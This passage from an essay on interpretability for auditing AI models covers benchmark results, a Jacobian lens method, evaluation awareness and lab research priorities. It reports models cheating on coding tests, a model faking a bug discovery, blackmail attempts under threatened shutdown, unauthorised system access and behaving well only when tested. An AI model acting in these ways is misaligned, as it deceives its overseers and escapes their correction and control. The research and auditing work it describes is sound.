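The internal tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit anyway. SAEs helped most with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific legislation. The SAE's active features included several about regulation and AI governance. The agent identified the scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone and eight with an SAE, but in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

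Useful evidence didn't always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. More capable agents might make better use of such clues, so part of the deficit may be due to the agent rather than the tools.

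These results also apply only to searching. All 56 models had something to find, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. An auditor who wants to certify models, or to run a detector on millions of conversations, needs to know that rate.

### Reading concepts that a model does not express

Anthropic's researchers have also assessed the company's released models by inspecting their internals. On the researchers' existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting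 prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

To find that direction, the researchers had to suspect evaluation awareness in the first place. In July 2026, Anthropic published a tool that can be used without a suspect, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated the matrix

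$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The derivative measures how a small change there affects the final stream at the same position or a later one, and the average runs over positions in a thousand prompts. The score of every token in the vocabulary is then

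$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. The averaging is there to separate concepts that the model is generally ready to express from effects peculiar to one prompt. If a direction raises the logit of "fraud" by 3 in one prompt out of a thousand and has no effect in the others, its average effect is 0.003. A direction that raises the logit by 0.5 in every prompt has an average of 0.5.

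The researchers applied the lens to transcripts from their audits. In one, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a bug in some code. When it failed, it decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" was among the lens's top words at the comma where the model changed its plan. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before anything in the model's own text suggested deception. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results about Anthropic and left them out of its answer. The lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads.

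Readings like these are only correlations, and a reader who already knows how a transcript ends can easily pick out the words that fit. The researchers therefore also intervened in one case. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is also having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. They removed the directions for nearly 30 words such as "fictional" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

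| | Unchanged model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model stated that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

This is good evidence that recognising the test helped to prevent blackmail, although the altered model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs. According to Nanda and colleagues, it is difficult in all such experiments to show that the behaviour changed because the model no longer recognised the test, and not because of a side effect of the intervention.

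All these audits relied on directions in the residual stream. The study examines heads only as the means of moving concepts between tokens. The researchers ranked the heads in the relevant layers by how strongly and accurately their OV circuits copy the lens's directions, and called the top 1% "broadcast heads". Removing these heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when the researchers inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model what it noticed, removing the broadcast heads reduced the share of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads caused no drop.

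The broadcast heads meet much of the definition of a module, since they are necessary for one function and removing them does little to ordinary prediction. However, this is only a single dissociation, and it may arise simply because reporting an inserted concept is harder than predicting the next word. An auditor could in principle watch these heads for signs of deception, but the audits didn't use them.

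The lens gives its readings as single tokens, and these are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A well-practised behaviour might also bypass the representations the lens reads. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some token positions had added a lot of noise to the average, and released a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

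The lens can also miss a fault if the auditor uses the wrong prompts. The researchers tried it on a model that had learned to cheat in programming tasks. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" ranked highly at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests but did not appear on other prompts. The words had already appeared earlier in training, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised it. The lens may therefore have detected the content of those documents as well as the model's tendency to cheat.

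Results on planted faults may also depend on how well researchers plant them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports on clinical models with planted biases. Among those with a gender bias, the lens revealed less about the bias in models that had kept more of their original conversational quality (a correlation of −0.40). If the most natural models are the hardest to read, tests on less natural ones will overstate how well the lens works.

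### Why two laboratories changed course

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced its decision in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with the progress of that approach, including their own work on it. They list superposition across layers, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders among the obstacles. Models have also become harder to describe completely, because an agent's behaviour can depend on many steps of sampled text and on the results of the tools it uses.

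Their other reason is that they had been measuring the wrong thing. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. This told them little about what SAEs were good for. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but tests showed that this prediction was mostly wrong. They now choose a task first, such as extracting a hidden goal, and try the simplest methods before more elaborate ones.

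Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026, and now favours research likely to affect safety work within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, auditors have more need to read activations directly.

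The other reason to inspect components is to investigate incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company blames both its own operational security and motivated reasoning by the models. A model's written explanation may not be enough to establish whether its reasoning was motivated, because that depends partly on its internal state.

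Explaining incidents and monitoring for known problems don't require understanding every part of a model, so the change suits the work both companies most need now. It helps less with certification. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If Nanda is right, nobody will be able to certify a model by inspecting its internals.

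*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once interpretability has to compete with black-box methods on practical tasks, only the research that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces any understanding. It is also hard to predict which basic findings will be useful. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in toy models, later helped explain the rhyme-matching head in Claude Haiku 3.5.

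Nanda and colleagues reply that a practical task can test understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops it. They still want the ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, which seems right for audits. Full decomposition offers an auditor little today, since VPD has not achieved it reliably even for a small model. But it is the only line of research that aims at the coverage a certificate would need, and AI agents that describe neurons automatically have made the labour less of an obstacle than it was in 2025.

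### The risks of a partial map

In their survey of interpretability for safety, Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that seemed to look for out-of-place cities is a good example, because an auditor who examined only the chosen sentences would have missed what else it does on ordinary text.

Checking explanations more strictly would reduce this risk. The University of Oxford, whose researchers led the survey, says it proposes judging an explanation by its accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and ease of understanding. An auditor who reports completeness separately is less likely to mistake a convincing account of some parts for an account of the whole model. Behavioural tests can also create false confidence. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% came from such a test, and by changing the model's activations,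 researchers showed that it was misleading.

A method may also work on the data researchers studied but fail in deployment. Descriptions of neurons and features come mostly from ordinary text, while the incidents at Anthropic happened in long sessions with tool use. An investigator explaining an incident avoids this problem by working on the transcript in which the model misbehaved, so the explanation doesn't have to hold anywhere else. For detectors, the best precaution is to test them on transcripts like those they will monitor and to repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model. Certification has no such remedy, because nobody can collect every input a model will receive.

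The survey also warns that methods for locating refusal heads can help someone disable refusal, and that work on internal methods could divert effort from other safety work. This diversion is more serious if internal methods find nothing that less demanding behavioural tests miss. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are suited to the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. The AuditBench results are discouraging, because the best prompting tools did better than every internal tool, and the internal tools didn't help with the models that had learned to hide their behaviour most thoroughly.

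The strongest argument for internal methods is that they fail for different reasons than prompting does. Prompting finds a fault only if it shows up in some output, and it may never show up if the model recognises that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is the clearest case so far in which an internal method changed the result of an audit. AuditBench leaves open whether internal tools add anything to good prompting, because the agent had those tools with ordinary chat, not with the best prompting tool. A better comparison would give the agent the best prompting tool in every run and an internal tool in half of them.
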